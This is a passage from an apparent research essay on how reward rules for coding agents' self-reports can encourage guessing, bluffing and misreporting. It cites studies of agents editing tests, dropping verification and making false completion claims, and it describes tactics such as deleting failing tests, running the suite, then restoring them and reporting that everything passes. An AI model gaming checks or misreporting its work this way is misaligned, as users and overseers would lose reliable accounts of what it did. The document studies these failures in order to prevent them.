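Changes that the agent made and then undid leave no trace in the final state. If the agent had restored the setting's old name at step 16, "I never changed config.py" would earn +1. Safeguards can also hide changes. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that agents edited the test files at rates of 2.4–19.4% before the developers added a defense. The system now withholds the tests until grading and reverts any edits to them. This stops an agent from passing by weakening the tests, but a matcher that checked only the graded files would accept "I did not touch the tests" even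 if the agent had edited them.

Checking only the final state penalizes an agent for honestly reporting problems it later fixed. Suppose the agent had noticed the broken build and repaired it, so that all 48 tests pass at the end. If it reports that "At first, two tests failed", the matcher can't find those failures in the final state, and the claim scores −1. An agent that didn't mention the failures would lose no points. Yet the user might well want to know about them, because those two tests show which behavior the repair changed.

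The last error is blaming the agent for changes it didn't make. If a colleague reverts parser.py between the report and the inspection, "parser.py contains the repair" earns −1 although it was true when the agent wrote it. Problems in the grading environment can also cause this error. *LEGO-RL* lists cases in which the repository had not been built completely or the grader needed a network connection. For an incomplete build, the developers report a setup failure instead of giving the agent zero, much like returning "undetermined". They also found the reverse problem in 2.5% of cases, where the grader itself applied the reference fix, so "the bug is fixed" would be true of the graded code even if the agent had done nothing.

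Any-step matching gets most claims about the history right but makes the opposite errors. It rewards "the build passes" because that was true at step 12, so the agent loses no reward by breaking the build afterward. It also rewards contradictory claims. A report could get +1 for "debug.log does not exist", which was true after step 3, and another +1 for "debug.log exists", which was true after step 4. If the matcher treats "never" as "not so far", it also accepts "I never changed config.py", because that was true at step 1.

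It would even reward a claim about a state that the agent created only to make the claim true. An agent that couldn't repair two failing tests could delete them, run the suite, put them back and report that all the tests pass. The final check would catch this.

### What an unchecked claim earns

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much these errors matter for what an agent learns. A supported claim earns +1, a contradicted claim −1 and an undetermined claim 0. Let p be the probability that the late edit broke the build, and let c be the reward the agent loses by running the build again, perhaps through a penalty on long runs.

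Under final-state matching, an agent that writes "the build passes" without checking is right with probability 1 − p and wrong with probability p, so on average it earns

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If it runs the build again and reports whatever it finds, the claim is true in either case and the agent earns 1 − c. Rerunning therefore pays when 1 − c is greater than 1 − 2p, which means when c < 2p. (If p is above one half, the better guess is that the build is broken, and rerunning pays when c < 2(1 − p).)

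The table uses p = 0.1 and c = 0.3. The last row assumes that the matcher has only the record, in which config.py changed after the last build.

| Matching rule | Unchecked "the build passes" | Rerun and report the result | Rerunning pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state | 1 − 2p = 0.8 | 1 − c = 0.7 | c < 2p |
| Any-step | 1 | 0.7 | Never |
| Dated | 0.8 | 0.7 | c < 2p |
| Still-valid | 0 | 0.7 | c < 1 |

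With these numbers, final-state matching rewards guessing more than checking. In nine tasks out of ten the edit is harmless, and guessing scores 0.3 more than checking. In the tenth the edit breaks the build, and guessing scores 1.7 less. Averaged over all ten tasks, guessing gains 0.27 and loses 0.17, so training would tend to produce an agent that doesn't check and is wrong one time in ten.

Realistic values of p may be lower still. Of the coding runs that reached a correct fix in Cim and colleagues' study, 1–8% ended with it broken. This percentage isn't quite the same as p, but if p were 0.08, an unchecked claim would have an expected reward of 0.84, and rerunning would be worthwhile only if its penalty were less than 0.16.

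A larger penalty for false claims would discourage them, but final-state matching would also apply it to true claims about past actions. If a contradicted claim loses L points instead of 1, an unchecked claim earns 1 − p(1 + L), and rerunning gives a higher score when c < p(1 + L). In the example, L has to be greater than 2. The agent would then lose more than 2 points for truthfully writing "I created debug.log" if the file no longer existed at the end of the run.

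The final-state rule has an advantage when some edits are riskier than others. The calculation so far has used the same p for every edit, but a good agent can predict that renaming a setting is riskier than correcting a comment. Final-state matching would encourage it to rerun the build only after renaming the setting. Still-valid matching requires a new check after any relevant change, and in the example nine of every ten reruns would find nothing wrong.

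The calculation also leaves out the task reward. Suppose a working program earns T, and the agent can repair any broken build it finds without further loss of reward. Rerunning then adds pT to the expected reward, and under final-state matching it is worthwhile when c < p(2 + T). With T = 5 and p = 0.1, the limit on c rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the check in the example becomes worthwhile. The task reward thus gives the agent a reason to test its work. The incentive to guess is strongest when the agent lacks that reason, for instance when it has run out of ideas and couldn't repair a fault that a new build revealed.

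### When every sentence is true and the user learns too little

Dated matching removes the penalty for true statements about earlier states, but it also lets the agent score easily with them. Reporting that "The build succeeded at step 12" is certain to score +1 and takes no effort. Whether the agent will say anything about the delivered program depends on how the training program combines the scores of several claims.

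If the reward is the average of the claims' scores, a report with only the claim about step 12 scores 1. Adding an unchecked "the build passes" lowers the expected score to 1 − p, and adding a checked claim lowers it to 1 − c, because c is deducted for the check. The highest-scoring report therefore leaves out the end state, and the user would install a broken program even though every sentence in the report is true.

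If the program adds up the scores instead, the agent gains by including the claim about the end state, but it also gains by including any other safe claim. It could list every file it read and collect a point for each.

A more direct solution is to require every report to state whether the delivered program builds, and to accept "I have not rebuilt it since renaming a setting" as an answer. Someone then has to decide how much to reward that answer. Dated matching would give it the full +1 because it is a true claim about the run, but then no agent would gain by rerunning anything. If the answer earned 0, agents under final-state matching would prefer to guess whenever p was below one half.

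An intermediate value for the admission works better when the matcher also requires current evidence. Suppose the admission earns 0.5 and an unchecked "the build passes" earns 0, as in the last row of the table. If checking subtracts 0.3 from an agent's reward, the agent will run the build and earn 0.7. If checking subtracts 0.6, the agent would earn only 0.4 by running the build, so it will admit that it hasn't checked. Both answers are useful to the user, and guessing is the worst choice in both cases.

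### What training experiments have measured

The calculation predicts that agents will stop checking when guessing yields almost as much reward. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports this behavior in a related task, where an agent judges whether programs are correct and can run them before answering. In a diagnostic training run where the reward depended only on the verdict, the agent's tool calls fell from an average of 4.9 per attempt to below one. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

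This probably happened because 85% of the programs in the training set were faulty, so an agent could usually be right without testing anything. In the terms used above, p = 0.15, so a guess earns 0.7 and a check is worthwhile only if it reduces the reward by less than 0.3. The researchers changed the reward so that a correct verdict of "faulty" earned little unless the agent also supplied an input that made the program fail. This is similar to the last row of the table because it rewards evidence rather than a lucky verdict.

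Bottman and Oblomkov found that comparing the average rewards for checked and unchecked answers predicted well whether training would lead a model to bluff. In seven conditions with small models, no model ended up mostly bluffing when the average reward was higher for checked answers. When it was lower, most models ended up bluffing. A few did not when it was only slightly lower, because practice made their checked answers succeed more often before bluffing had replaced them.

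Rewarding the honest answer too generously has done harm. When a checked "this program is buggy" earned three times the average reward of an unchecked "correct", two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A generous reward for "I have not rebuilt it" could similarly lead agents to give that answer even when they had a fresh result.

Second, the order of training mattered. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a generous reward for checked answers, then cut the reward to just below the threshold. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When the same model was trained at the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to 4–15% and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. For coding agents, this suggests keeping the burden of reruns low early in training and letting it rise once checking has become a habit. This is a guess, since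 the result comes from a different task and might not carry over.

In both experiments, models judged programs or logic problems that others had supplied. Neither experiment rewarded an agent's account of its own run, and neither did AgentLTL's training, which gave rewards for following a procedure and for the answer. The errors with debug.log and the early test failures are therefore still predictions. They follow from the scoring rule, but how strongly a model would respond depends on how often such claims come up and how much of the total reward they affect.

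### How laboratories measure false reports

Developers of the largest models now publish some figures on false reports, though they don't all measure the same thing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of "coding deception", which measures how often the model's final response misleads the user about completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks because they tend to provoke such behavior, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The description of the test doesn't specify whether the grader compares the claims with the final files, the record of the run or both. This would determine whether "the build succeeded" counts as misleading in a run like the invented example.

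A second test in the same document has a much clearer standard. It gives the model a task that needs a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to acknowledge this. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Because the tool is missing throughout the run, a matcher would get the same result whichever step it checked. This makes the test easy to score, but the test does not measure whether a model confuses an earlier state with a later one.

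Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an automated behavioral audit, the model was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Measuring false claims of completion is useful, but it might not catch an agent that completed the task and misreported how, or one that reported the result correctly but relied on an outdated check.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to summarize a prewritten coding transcript that contains failures a user could easily miss, such as tests that didn't pass. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an account of Anthropic's June system card by the marketing agency Digital Applied, Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The people who build such a test know what happened at each step, so they could use it to study timing directly.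 One transcript could contain a failure that the agent later repaired, and another a passing build that a later edit broke. A good summary would mention the failure as a past problem and would not claim that the build still passes.

Laboratories could also measure how often training rewards a false report. Anthropic already does this for cheating. A model reads samples of the training runs, looks for attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and assesses whether each attempt was rewarded. In a large family of coding tasks, the rate of rewarded cheating was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. Counting rewarded false reports in the same way, by the types of error described above, would show which errors are common enough to worry about.

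### Scoring the report separately from the task

Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the task and the report separately. A single score for the finished work is the same whether a failed agent admits the failure or claims success, and a false sentence in the report of a successful run doesn't lower it.

They propose a test in which the work stays the same and only the report varies. For the invented run, the three versions could be:

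- Overstated: "The build passes."
- Faithful: "The build and all the tests passed at step 12. I renamed a setting afterward and have not rebuilt since."
- Over-hedged: "I made some changes but can't say whether anything works."

All three versions should get the same credit for the task, because they describe the same broken program. The faithful version should get the highest report score. The third version is in the test because a reward that only penalizes false claims would favor it or saying nothing. The agent does know that the build worked at step 12, and that fact would help the user find the edit that broke it.

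One disputed claim from the study shows why the size of a correction matters. An agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the code without using it. A faithful correction would keep the six places it updated and flag the seventh. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the six updates the agent did make.

Yang and colleagues suggest training agents with feedback on each claim that identifies the discrepancy and the record that proves it. A detector could provide this feedback for large numbers of runs. Theirs caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. If each flagged claim scored −1 and each unflagged claim scored +1, an unfaithful claim would average −0.74 and a faithful one +0.96.

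It might not last, because the averages describe claims by agents that had not been trained against the detector. Training would reinforce the false claims that the detector missed, so the agent could come to write more of that kind. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which a model that simulated the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success to them. A judge then gave it higher scores, but its predictions became no more accurate. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether training on their detector's feedback would make reports more faithful or slow the agents' work.

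Occasional checks by replay could limit this. Suppose a trainer rebuilds the relevant state for a random fraction q of the claims and subtracts L points for each false one it finds. A false claim that always fools the detector then earns (1 − q) − qL points on average, which is negative when q is greater than 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9, checking a little more than one claim in ten would be enough. A penalty that large is tolerable only if the replay stops at the step the claim refers to. If the check used the final state instead, it would subtract 9 points for the true claim "I created debug.log" when the file had later been deleted.
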